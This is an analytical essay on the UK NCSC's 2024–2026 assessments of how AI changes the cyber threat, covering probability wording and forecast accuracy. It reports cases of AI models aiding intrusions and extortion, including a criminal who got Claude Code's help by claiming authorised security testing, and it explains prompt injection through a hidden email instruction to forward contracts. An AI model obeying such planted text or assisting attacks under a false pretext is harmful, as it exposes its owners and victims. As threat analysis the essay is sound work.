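# The UK National Cyber Security Centre's assessments of how AI will change the cyber threat

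## How the NCSC reaches its judgements and what its probability words mean

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the British government's technical authority on cyber security and part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It advises organisations and the public on protecting their systems and helps to manage serious attacks. Its analytical team, NCSC Assessment (NCSC-A), studies who threatens the UK's computer networks and how that threat may change. Three of the team's public papers deal with attackers' use of artificial intelligence. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out on 24 January 2024 and looked two years ahead. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed on 7 May 2025. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* came out in November 2026 and looks ahead to 2028. NCSC-A gives probability words fixed meanings in its forecasts, so "likely"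 and "highly likely" stand for different ranges of percentages.

### The stages of an attack

Many of the forecasts concern only one stage of an attack, so it helps to follow an attack through. Suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from a manufacturer. It begins with reconnaissance, which means researching the target to find ways in. The group might read staff profiles on social media or scan the company's internet-facing machines for out-of-date software.

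The group then needs access. It can try social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access or information. The most common form is phishing, a deceptive message that gets an employee to open a malicious file or type a password into a fake page. The group can also exploit a flaw in software. A known vulnerability is a flaw for which the vendor has issued a fix, so attackers can use it only against owners who have not installed that fix. A zero-day is a flaw with no fix yet, so almost everyone running the software is exposed. Finding flaws and writing code to exploit them is called vulnerability research and exploit development (VRED), and it has traditionally required a lot of skill.

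The first machine a group breaks into rarely holds what it wants, so the group spreads to others in the same network (lateral movement) until it finds valuable files, and copies them out (exfiltration). A ransomware group then locks the originals with malicious software and demands money for the key, and often more money to keep the copies private. A state's spies would take much the same steps but stop after copying the files.

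The NCSC calls attackers' methods tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), and it calls the gain in capability an attacker gets from AI "uplift". In 2024 NCSC-A rated the uplift separately for each kind of activity, because AI might help a great deal with one and hardly at all with another. For example, a chatbot that writes a flawless English email for a criminal who speaks no English doesn't thereby help the criminal get from a receptionist's laptop to the payroll server.

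### How NCSC-A works

The papers briefly describe NCSC-A's method. The team combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources with expert input from government, industry and international partners to reach what it calls independent key judgements. It is part of a wider intelligence assessment profession. According to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post dating from 2005, leads more than 1,700 analysts across government and maintains their standards.

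Under those standards, analysts should separate judgements based on information from those based on assumption, weigh rival hypotheses, explain any change from earlier assessments, and keep a fully referenced version for audit (PHIA, 2025). A judgement should also be falsifiable, with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe.

Little of this apparatus is made public. The 2024 and 2025 papers contain no evidence notes, descriptions of actual incidents, or base rates such as the number of attacks in the previous year or the share that involved AI. NCSC-A also did not set out criteria for deciding afterwards whether a forecast had come true. The closest it came was in the 2024 paper, where it wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. This is a poor test because attacks can also increase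 when more criminals start carrying them out, companies put more machines online, or a war starts.

The NCSC states some of its assumptions. In 2024 it assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, meaning systems advanced enough to transform society, and noted that a breakthrough could affect malware and zero-days. In 2025 it warned that technical surprise was likely.

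There is a fair case for publishing in this form. A footnote identifying an intercepted conversation would probably end such conversations, and even a precise figure can reveal to an adversary what an agency is able to see. The papers are also public warnings, intended partly for sole traders and small firms. The NCSC's press release for the 2024 assessment, *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, presented the forecast alongside the government's £2.6 billion investment in cyber resilience, and in the 2025 paper the NCSC urges organisations to follow its guidance. Someone deciding whether to install this week's updates needs to know little more than whether the threat is rising or falling.

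The case is weaker for a hospital trust that has to decide how much to spend, since "more" could mean a tenth more or ten times more. Secrecy can explain why NCSC-A leaves out its sources, but it seems a weaker reason for not defining an increase, because NCSC-A could do that without revealing how it knows.

### The probability yardstick

The NCSC says it uses the PHIA probability yardstick every time it makes an assessment, judgement or prediction. It prints the scale once, as an image near the front of the paper, and uses only the words after that. The ranges below come from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The two right-hand columns show how often each phrase occurs in the first two AI assessments.

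| Phrase | Probability | Uses in January 2024 | Uses in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | 0 | 1 |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% | 1 | 1 |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% | 3 | 2 |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to 75% | 4 | 3 |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% | 6 | 10 |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% | 9 | 19 |

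The scale leaves gaps of about five percentage points between the ranges for its phrases. It has no phrase for 50% or 93%, so an analyst whose estimate is either figure has to move it up or down. "Realistic possibility" covers only probabilities below 50%, so it describes something that is less likely to happen than not.

Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's analytical arm, developed a common yardstick for probability words in the early 2000s to address a much older problem, that people interpret the same words differently. *Assessing Assessments*, an article by Hetherington and Dear in the RAF's *Air Power Review*, describes how American officials discussing a possible Soviet attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 took the same words to mean radically different chances. PHIA gives two further reasons for using a fixed list of terms. Numbers alone would look too precise, since most intelligence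 judgements do not rest on quantitative data. A fixed list also stops analysts from writing that something "might" happen, which sounds like a judgement but does not commit them to any level of probability.

The ranges have changed over the years, so anyone checking an old assessment needs the yardstick that was in use when it was written. In the version that Hetherington and Dear reproduce, "realistic probability" ran from 25% to 50% and "highly likely" from 75% to 85%.

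Two judgements can have the same probability but rest on evidence of very different quality. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and the evidence for that figure is excellent. An analyst might also give a 50% chance to a coup in a country with no reliable informants, but one new report could move that figure to 20%. PHIA therefore has a separate Analytical Confidence Rating of High, Moderate or Low, which analysts base on the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. The 2024 and 2025 AI assessments carry no such ratings. "Almost certain" in them means a probability of about 95% or more, but the reader cannot tell how well supported that judgement is. A rating would have been useful because AI is such a volatile subject.

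PHIA says it chose terms to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible, but readers vary a lot around the average. The largest open dataset on how people interpret such terms comes from an online quiz by Adam Kucharski. More than 5,000 people compared pairs of phrases and then gave each of 19 phrases a number from 0 to 100% (Kucharski, *CAPphrase*, 2026). The participants chose to take part, so they are not a random sample of the public. Even so, Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports that "realistic possibility", one of the yardstick's terms, had the highest variance of all the phrases. The 2025 assessment uses that phrase for one of its most serious claims, that critical systems may become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.

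NCSC-A could help readers interpret its probability terms as intended by including the numerical range at each use, as in "highly likely (80–90%)", which would add only a few characters. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested with 1,202 people whether words, numbers or both together brought readers closest to a scheme of this kind. Numbers alone and words with numbers both beat words alone on all three measures of agreement.

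### Why the forecasts are hard to score

Most of the probability phrases in the table are "highly likely" or "almost certain", with 15 of 23 in 2024 and 29 of 36 in 2025. The 2025 count includes section headings, several of which repeat a key judgement, and excludes two everyday uses of "likely" in the definition of a zero-day. Without the headings, "highly likely" and "almost certain" still make up about four in five of the 2025 total.

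If the NCSC uses the yardstick as PHIA defines it, only one or two of the 28 "almost certain" statements in the two papers should prove wrong, and about two or three of the 16 "highly likely" ones. If none of the 16 proved wrong, that would hint at too little confidence. But the statements overlap so much that they amount to far fewer than 44 separate predictions, and many of them could hardly prove wrong.

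The first key judgement of the 2024 assessment is that AI "will almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks". It gives no size for the increase, so one additional attack would satisfy the wording. It also gives no baseline. If the claim compares 2025 with 2023, a rise unrelated to AI would appear to confirm it. If it compares the real world with a world without AI, it could be true even while attacks fell, and nobody can observe a world without AI to check. It is also unclear which attacks count, given that many victims never report them. An analyst can honestly be 95% sure of such a statement because it excludes so little, but the reader learns less from it than the percentage suggests.

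A forecast that the NCSC will handle at least 50% more incidents in 2025 than in 2023 would tell the reader more, because it specifies what is being measured, the size of the increase and the date. An analyst would surely give it a lower probability.

Probability forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, the squared distance between forecast and outcome, (f − o)², where f is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 95% forecast scores 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.9025 if it does not, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Verbal forecasts can be scored this way because the yardstick supplies a usable f. But a claim that something will increase by an unspecified amount gives no clear way to decide whether o is 1 or 0. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*,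 used a method in which readers assign probabilities to imprecise forecasts, which helps determine f but not o.

Loose timeframes also make judgements harder to score. Hetherington and Dear cite the UK's terrorism threat level, which then stood at "severe", meaning that an attack was highly likely, but specified no period. It was absurd as a forecast for the next 24 hours. The NCSC does better, since most of its judgements run to 2025 or 2027, but some run to a given year "and beyond" or for "the decade to come". Others are conditional, such as the claim about critical systems, which applies only if defences lag or stay as they are and so can't be scored if they improve.

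A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. Hetherington and Dear raise this problem for military intelligence, where a commander who acts on a prediction may prevent the event. Similarly, if hospitals patch faster because of an NCSC paper, fewer of the predicted attacks will happen.

### What is known about the accuracy of intelligence forecasts

Nobody appears to have published accuracy figures for NCSC-A, or for British intelligence assessment generally. Hetherington and Dear, writing in about 2016, found no mechanism that recorded how often British military intelligence analysts were right. Most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (Manger and van der Weide, 2025) explains that secrecy is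 part of the reason, because a published score could show adversaries what an agency can predict and what interests it. Another reason is fear of public criticism.

The best evidence from an allied country comes from Canada, and it is encouraging. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 forecasts with outcomes established by subject experts. A strategic intelligence unit had made the forecasts between 2005 and 2011, each with a numerical probability. About 94% of the forecasts fell on the right side of 50%, and the mean Brier score was 0.074. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they rated at 90% happened more often than that, and Mandel and Barnes suggest correcting 90% to 100%.

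Even there, about a fifth of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, typically because the analysts had not defined the event clearly enough. The pair's follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), again found good calibration and underconfidence, but could code only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts. These good results cover only the forecasts that could be scored.

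Other evidence suggests overconfidence instead. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) collected 63,130 probability estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials of NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time. These were quick survey answers, though, while finished assessments go through sourcing and expert comment. Friedman also cites a study of 199 American judgements on nuclear proliferation, which were overconfident at first and improved over time.

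The Canadian unit is the closer parallel to NCSC-A because it too produced considered written assessments. Its forecasts give some reason to take "almost certain" seriously when the statement is specific. But they concerned geopolitics and covered no more than about a year, while NCSC-A forecast the effects of a fast-moving technology over two years or more.

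## The January 2024 assessment and how its forecasts fared

The January 2024 paper has eleven numbered paragraphs and one table. In it, NCSC-A expected attackers to use AI mainly to get better at what they already did. Criminals would use chatbots to remove spelling mistakes from phishing emails, and spies would use models to help pick which files were worth copying. Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, called this "evolutionary not revolutionary" in its press release.

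NCSC-A also expected the gains to be uneven, because advanced uses of AI required good training data, expertise and money. Its main example was malware that current security filters would miss. It thought a model could write such malware only after training on high-quality exploit data, and it saw only a realistic possibility (somewhat under 50%) that even highly capable states had enough malware to train one. It therefore considered it highly likely that sophisticated uses would remain limited to the few attackers with the necessary data, expertise and money. It thought this might change later, as attackers stole more training data and better models spread.

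These forecasts assume no breakthrough in transformative AI. They also exclude attacks on AI systems themselves, such as tricking a bank's chatbot into revealing account details. NCSC-A expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of the attackers' gains but did not estimate how much.

### The uplift table

NCSC-A rated the uplift over two years for three classes of attacker and five activities.

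| Activity | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime groups | Highly capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Uplift | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Significant uplift (from low base) | Uplift | Uplift |
| Tools (malware, exploits) | Moderate uplift (from low base) | Minimal uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift |
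| Lateral movement | No uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The key under the table lists four levels, from lowest to highest: minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift. Few readers would guess that plain "uplift" is larger than "moderate uplift", and NCSC-A itself does not seem to have kept to the scale. In paragraph 8 it forecast a "moderate" gain in social engineering, reconnaissance and exfiltration for less capable states and for companies that sell to states, but the table has plain "uplift" for two of those three areas.

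The cell for highly capable states and tools gives a probability and perhaps a size, while every other cell gives only a size. If "uplift" has its usual rank there, the cell means a slightly less than even chance of the second-largest gain on the scale. The probability presumably reflects doubt about whether those states have enough malware to train a model.

The tools row also seems to conflict with the text. It lists a moderate uplift for novices and only a minimal one for organised crime groups. In paragraph 6, NCSC-A judged it highly likely that only already capable attackers would gain any uplift in developing malware and exploits.

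One way to reconcile the two is that novices can use tools they couldn't build themselves. NCSC-A said capable groups would almost certainly sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. That explains why novices would gain at all, but it doesn't easily explain why they would gain more than the sellers. Criminals were already renting out ransomware in 2023, and if AI barely improves what a crime group can build, the kits the group sells will be barely better than the previous year's. For novices to gain more, AI would have to make the kits much cheaper or easier to use, which is possible, but NCSC-A didn't argue for it. The words "from low base" explain a little of the difference, since a small improvement matters more to someone who starts with almost nothing.

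A case from 2025 suggests a simpler answer, that paragraph 6 underestimated what novices could do. *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a seller in the UK who had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025, at $400 to $1,200 a package. The seller apparently could not implement encryption or fix faults without Claude, but the product encrypted files and used techniques for evading security software. Anthropic gives no number of buyers or victims, so the harm is unknown. Still, an unskilled person had made the tool as well as sold it, which fits the table and the forecast of a criminal market but contradicts the judgement that only capable attackers would benefit.

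### Phishing and reconnaissance

NCSC-A was almost certain that AI would make reconnaissance and social engineering "more effective, efficient, and harder to detect". The most direct test is a randomised trial. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities by offering a $5 gift card. The participants agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, and the researchers did not tell them that the study was about phishing. Each person then received one of four kinds of message:

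- an ordinary spam email, edited until it passed spam filters, which 12% clicked
- an email written by human experts, which 54% clicked
- an email that AI researched, wrote and sent without help, which 54% clicked
- an AI email that a person could correct before it went out, which 56% clicked

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind a figure of 54% could easily be 20 points higher or lower. The human experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each message to its recipient. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI matches an expert who studies every target. But such an expert would be slow. The researchers took about 34 minutes per target when they did the whole job by hand for four targets, while an automated email cost roughly four cents.

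The tool also did reconnaissance by searching the web for each participant. It produced an accurate and useful profile in 88% of cases and profiled the wrong person in 4%. Participants had supplied their affiliation and field of work when they signed up, an advantage that a criminal might lack.

A trial inside a large organisation also found that AI-written emails did roughly as well as human-written ones, though at much lower rates. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), researchers sent AI-written emails to 684 people, of whom about 13% clicked the link and 5% went on to enter data. The gap between 13% and 54% shows how much click rates depend on the setting, so neither figure is a good estimate of what a criminal would get.

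Neither trial tested novices, for whom NCSC-A forecast the largest gain. The closest comparison is between the spam email (12%) and the automated one (54%), but security researchers had built the automated tool and put a lot of work into its instructions. A beginner using a commercial chatbot would probably gain less.

The evidence therefore supports the forecast on effectiveness and efficiency. It is unclear whether phishing became harder to detect. AI emails fooled many people, but when Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet look for suspicious messages, it flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails. It flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 15%, which would make the filter useless in an office.

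Phishing can improve without more organisations noticing it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveys about 2,000 UK businesses each year, and its rounds of late 2023 and late 2025 coincide almost exactly with the start and end of the forecast period. According to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the share of businesses that had identified a phishing attack in the previous twelve months fell from 42% to 38% between those rounds. The share reporting that someone had impersonated them or their staff fell from 17% to 12%.

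These figures count businesses, so a firm that received one phishing email counts the same as one that received ten thousand. Some interviewees thought that phishing had become easier and more common, but DSIT could not tell whether attacks had increased or firms had got better at spotting them. The survey is also hard to use as a test of the forecast, because if AI makes phishing harder to detect, businesses will miss more of it and report less, and reported phishing could fall even if the forecast is right.

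The survey also gives little support to the broadest forecast, that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks. DSIT's estimate of all cyber crimes against businesses fell from 8.58 million to 5.19 million between the last two rounds, though a few heavily targeted firms can swing such an estimate. The share of businesses that lost revenue or share value after a breach or attack rose from 2% to 5%, while the share with any negative outcome did not change significantly. *UK cyber survey criticised over AI threat blindness* (Salivio, 2026) reports that security specialists doubted whether the government's approach matched the scale of AI-driven threats. The survey's categories do not separate attacks that used AI from the rest, so the forecast remains unsettled.

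### Inside the victim's network

In the most serious case that Anthropic described in August 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, a programming agent that can run commands on a computer, to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations within about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, extracted passwords, and gave advice during the break-ins on how to move through the victims' networks. It then sorted the stolen files and used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

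This closely fits NCSC-A's forecast that AI would let attackers analyse stolen data faster and so make attacks more damaging. Here, the criminal used the analysis to set the ransom. NCSC-A had also expected attackers to train AI on stolen data, but there is no sign of that in this case, where the criminal only had Claude read the files.

For lateral movement, NCSC-A had forecast no uplift for less-skilled attackers and minimal uplift for everyone else, but Anthropic reports that Claude Code gave the criminal in this case real-time help with that stage. The criminal was probably not a beginner, since they had given Claude Code a file of preferred techniques and a cover story about authorised security testing. Even so, Anthropic concluded that one person with AI could now have the impact of a whole team, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of minimal uplift, at least for this attacker.

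State-linked hackers also used Claude at this stage. Anthropic describes a Chinese group that spent nine months attacking Vietnamese targets, apparently including major telecommunications companies. The group used Claude to plan lateral movement, and its use of Claude covered 12 of the 14 categories in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gave a calmer account. By then the company had acted against more than 40 networks of abusive users, some of them running scams or propaganda. They were mostly adding AI to their existing methods, and in the hacking cases OpenAI found "no evidence of new tactics". One group, whose targets suggested it served Chinese intelligence, used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, but left implausible contact details in the signatures. OpenAI's *Disrupting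 malicious uses of AI* (2026), published a month after the forecast period ended, again describes attackers combining AI with traditional tools.

The two companies disagree less than it first appears, because the methods in Anthropic's cases were also old. Criminals were scanning for weak machines, stealing passwords and threatening to publish files long before chatbots. Each company sees only its own customers and chooses which cases to publish, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in finding that its models gave criminals nothing new. Even so, the forecast that the threat would come from improvements to existing methods is well supported.

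The forecast about who would get the advanced uses fared worse. NCSC-A had reasoned that an attacker needed quality data to train a model, so only the rich and expert would benefit. The attackers in Anthropic's cases instead rented a general-purpose model someone else had trained. NCSC-A had partly anticipated this, noting that public models already spared attackers the work of building their own for simple operations such as targeted phishing. It also saw a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less over time. But its main judgement was that sophisticated uses were "highly likely" to stay restricted, and by August 2025 the evidence contradicted it.

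In a related judgement, NCSC-A wrote that more advanced uses were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". This counts as supported, because no clear counterexample from 2024 stands out in the two companies' reports, although NCSC-A did not define "more advanced" and the Vietnamese campaign may have begun before the end of that year. The judgement held mostly because it covered only the eleven months from 24 January 2024, less than half of the two years the paper was meant to cover, and it was of little use to a company planning its defences for 2025.

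### The ransomware forecast

NCSC-A judged that AI would almost certainly improve phishing and reconnaissance, so criminals, including novices, would get into more networks. Ransomware gangs need that initial access, and phishing is an important way of getting it. NCSC-A therefore considered it "likely", meaning a 55% to 75% probability, that better access would contribute to the global ransomware threat.

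Lowering the probability at the last step was reasonable, because better phishing can have a small effect on the total. Suppose a gang gets 20 of every 100 break-ins through phishing. If AI doubles that number from 20 to 40, total break-ins rise by a fifth, to 120. If the gang has only enough people to extort 100 victims, the number of ransomware attacks doesn't change.

The NCSC's press release was firmer. Its headline said the global ransomware threat was "expected to rise with AI", and its text said that better access "will contribute" to the threat. It also listed ransomware among the attacks that AI would "almost certainly" increase. The change from "contribute" to "rise" also matters, because AI could contribute to the threat even as the threat fell, for example if it helped ten beginners start extorting people in the same year that police shut down two big gangs.

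Some reporters followed the press release or went further. The Record's *British intelligence warns AI will cause surge in ransomware volume and impact* described the NCSC as "almost certain" about a rise in ransomware attacks. Brady (2024), in *AI to amplify global ransomware threat, warns GCHQ*, said AI was poised to increase attacks "substantially", a size given in neither the paper nor the press release. The law firm Slaughter and May was more careful and kept the word "likely" in *GCHQ warns that AI will increase the global cyber threat*. TechRepublic's *UK Study* used the vaguer "may" in its headline.

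By the end of 2024 the NCSC was presenting the wider forecast as fact. In the opening statement of its annual review, the NCSC (2024) described criminals as "using AI to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks". In January, its first key judgement had been that AI would "almost certainly" have this effect.

Counts of ransomware attacks show conflicting trends. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) estimated that 1% of UK businesses, or about 19,000, had suffered a ransomware crime, up from less than 0.5% a year earlier. But between the two rounds DSIT had changed the question from attacks that got past security software to attacks with a ransom demand. A year later the estimate was 9,000 businesses. One per cent of the sample is about 20 businesses, so these estimates can change a lot by chance. The share of businesses that identified any ransomware attack, successful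 or not, fell from 3% in late 2023 to 1% in late 2025.

The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that ransomware gangs worldwide claimed 50% more attacks in 2025, while victims' payments fell from $892 million in 2024 to about $820 million. The figures come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. It will probably raise the 2025 total to around $900 million as it identifies more payments, which would turn the fall into a slight rise.

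According to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, the share of victims who paid fell from 72% in 2023 to 64% in 2024 and 29% in 2025, while the median payment more than quadrupled to nearly $60,000. The falling share makes the rise in claimed attacks harder to interpret, because gangs usually publish a victim's name to punish or pressure those who won't pay. If they named only the victims who refused, the fall from 64% to 29% would almost double the number of names even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

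Even a perfect count could not show AI's share of the total, because an investigator would need to know whether the criminals used AI in each attack and whether they would have succeeded without it. For example, a chatbot may have written an email to an employee who would have opened the attachment anyway. UK ransomware incidents were also already rising before the forecast, from 739 in the whole of 2022 to 874 in the first nine months of 2023, according to figures from the UK's data protection regulator in The Record's 2024 article. Google Cloud expects lower profits to push some gangs further towards stealing data and threatening to publish it, and ransomware totals may not include such attacks.

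Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) reported that 80% of ransomware attacks were AI-driven in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the company Safe Security. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after researchers ridiculed it (TechRadar, *Well, that is awkward*). According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, critics could not see how the team had established that AI was involved, and some of the malware the paper covered had been inactive for years.

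Kevin Beaumont, one of those critics, went to the other extreme, writing that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". In remarks quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he says incident responders still find that attackers get in by classic methods, such as using stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is good evidence against a figure like 80%, but weaker evidence against a small contribution from AI, because phishing is one way to steal a password and AI can help to find unpatched devices.

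It is therefore unclear whether the ransomware forecast came true. Anthropic's two criminal cases come closest to confirming it, but the extortionist never locked the files of his or her many victims, so this was not ransomware in the usual sense, and the UK seller's ransomware had no known victims. AI had probably contributed somewhat to the ransomware threat by January 2026, because good phishing had become so easy to produce, and "likely" was a reasonable word to use. The press release's forecast that ransomware would rise has less support, since the main evidence of a rise is a count that the gangs themselves publish.

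## The May 2025 assessment of the threat to 2027

The NCSC published its second forecast on 7 May 2025, the opening day of its CYBERUK conference in Manchester. Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the Cabinet Office, launched it in a speech, *Cyber is a poster child for growth* (McFadden, 2025). He described it as a newly declassified intelligence assessment and said it showed that AI would increase the frequency and intensity of attacks.

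Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods had all reported serious incidents in the previous few weeks, and McFadden described these as a wake-up call. He also said the NCSC had received almost 2,000 reports of attacks in 2024. Twelve were at the top end of severity, three times as many as in 2023. He did not attribute any of these attacks to AI, and the assessment mentions none of them.

The word "declassifying" suggests that a fuller, classified version exists, perhaps with the evidence and confidence ratings that the public one lacks.

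### What changed from 2024

In 2024 the NCSC wrote that AI would "primarily" help attackers with social engineering. In 2025 it judged it highly likely that the most significant development would come from AI-assisted VRED, the work of finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The words "phishing" and "ransomware" do not appear in the 2025 paper, and social engineering appears only in a list of activities for which attackers were almost certainly already using AI.

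NCSC-A did not explain the shift, although under its profession's standards analysts should explain changes from earlier assessments. It may have thought that AI-written phishing was already established and no longer needed a forecast.

The 2025 paper also omits the uplift table and its separate ratings for each stage of an attack. In 2024, NCSC-A had forecast that AI would give little or no help with lateral movement. The 2025 paper doesn't mention lateral movement, so it is unclear whether NCSC-A still believed this.

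The May 2025 assessment covered attacks on AI systems, which the 2024 paper had excluded. The NCSC judged that the spread of AI through the UK's technology almost certainly gives attackers more to target, particularly in critical national infrastructure (CNI), the systems a country depends on, such as power, water, hospitals and finance. It named prompt injection as one technique, in which an attacker feeds a model text that makes it act against its owner's wishes. The attacker can type the text in directly or hide it in something the model will read later. If a company lets an AI assistant read incoming email and search the company's files, for example, a criminal could send an email containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest contracts.

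NCSC-A said only that "there is a risk" that companies building AI will put fast releases ahead of security. The press release, NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, said developers "will almost certainly" do this. Computer Weekly's *UK critical systems at risk from 'digital divide' created by AI threats* then attributed the stronger wording to the report itself.

The last big change is in how the NCSC treats surprises. The 2024 forecasts assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, so a breakthrough would have excused any forecast that failed. In 2025 the NCSC dropped the assumption and wrote "Technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a probability of about 55% to 75%. It did not say what would count as a surprise. The NCSC is now more honest about a fast-moving field, but its forecasts are also harder to get right, because each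 probability should now allow for surprises. That is easy for a statement such as "AI will make attacks more effective", since most surprises in AI would make it more true, but much harder for a forecast that something will not happen.

### The race to install fixes

When a software vendor publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see which lines changed and work out what the flaw was. They then write code to exploit it and search the internet for machines that still run the old version. Installing the fix protects a machine from that attack, so owners need to install it before attackers reach their machines.

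The NCSC said that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. It also judged that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities and so increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

If a firm installs every fix 14 days after release and attackers need 10 days to produce a working exploit, the firm is exposed for 4 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days, the firm is exposed for 11 days, although it is no slower than before. A firm that installs fixes within 2 days avoids this exposure in both cases.

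Many British firms are probably slow to apply security updates. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a government finding that only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying them within two weeks. Some of the rest may have automatic updates and no written policy, so the share exposed could be smaller than 68%.

The NCSC had already written in 2024 that the time to exploitation was falling and that AI was highly likely to make the problem worse. At that point it expected AI to help by finding vulnerable machines faster. In 2025 it expected AI to help with the exploitation as well, and it raised the probability to "almost certain".

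This is one of the paper's better forecasts because researchers can measure how long attackers take to exploit a flaw. A starting figure would improve it, since "days" could mean two or nine.

NCSC-A was most concerned about CNI and its suppliers, and thought it highly likely that faster exploitation would increase the threat to them. It singled out poorly secured operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Operators often can't update these computers without stopping the equipment, so even diligent operators may not fix a flaw before attackers exploit it.

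AI can also help defenders. Murphy and Stone describe how Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that human reviewers had missed. The flaw was fixed before release, so users did not have to install an update before attackers could exploit it. When AI helps a vendor fix a flaw in software already in use, however, owners have another update to install.

### Zero-days and critical systems

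The forecast on zero-days is narrower and a little less confident. The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that AI would improve the discovery and exploitation of zero-days, but only for skilled attackers who can fine-tune a model (train an existing one further on specialised material) or build their own. This makes sense because an attacker looking for a zero-day has no published fix to work from. The reward is also larger, since even firms that install every update immediately are exposed.

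Even so, this was a considerable change from the 2024 paper, which mentioned zero-days only when discussing what a breakthrough in AI might affect. Sixteen months later, NCSC-A expected progress on them without assuming a breakthrough.

It then forecast a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lag or do not change. That is a little less than an even chance, which seems too low. NCSC-A had just judged it highly likely that skilled attackers would get better at finding zero-days. If they do and defences stand still, critical systems would seem almost by definition to become more vulnerable.

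There are ways to defend the figure. Some critical systems have no connection to the internet, so a new flaw may not help an attacker reach them. The most advanced states may already be able to get into many of the others, in which case AI would add little. Or NCSC-A may have meant a large increase in vulnerability without saying so.

Some accounts of the assessment left out both the condition and the probability. ISMS.online's *Where AI Threats Are Heading and What to Do About Them* said that skilled attackers "will" use AI to engineer zero-day exploits, "making critical systems more vulnerable by 2027". The headline of the NCSC's own press release likewise described critical systems as "at increased risk".

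### Who gains

Without the table, a reader has to collect the judgements on each kind of attacker from several paragraphs.

| Attacker | What NCSC-A expected | Probability phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable states | They alone can use AI's full potential in advanced operations "in the near-term" | None |
| Most other groups | They use or adapt commercial and open-source models | Almost certain |
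| Companies selling intrusion tools | They build AI into their products | Almost certain |
| Skilled criminals | They get around the safeguards on AI models and security-testing tools, and sell the results as a service | Highly likely |
| Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire, hacktivists | They gain uplift "from a low base" in opportunistic information gathering and disruption | None |

Two of the five judgements have no probability phrase, although the NCSC says it uses the yardstick for every judgement. One of the two, among the most important in the paper, is that only highly capable states can make full use of AI.

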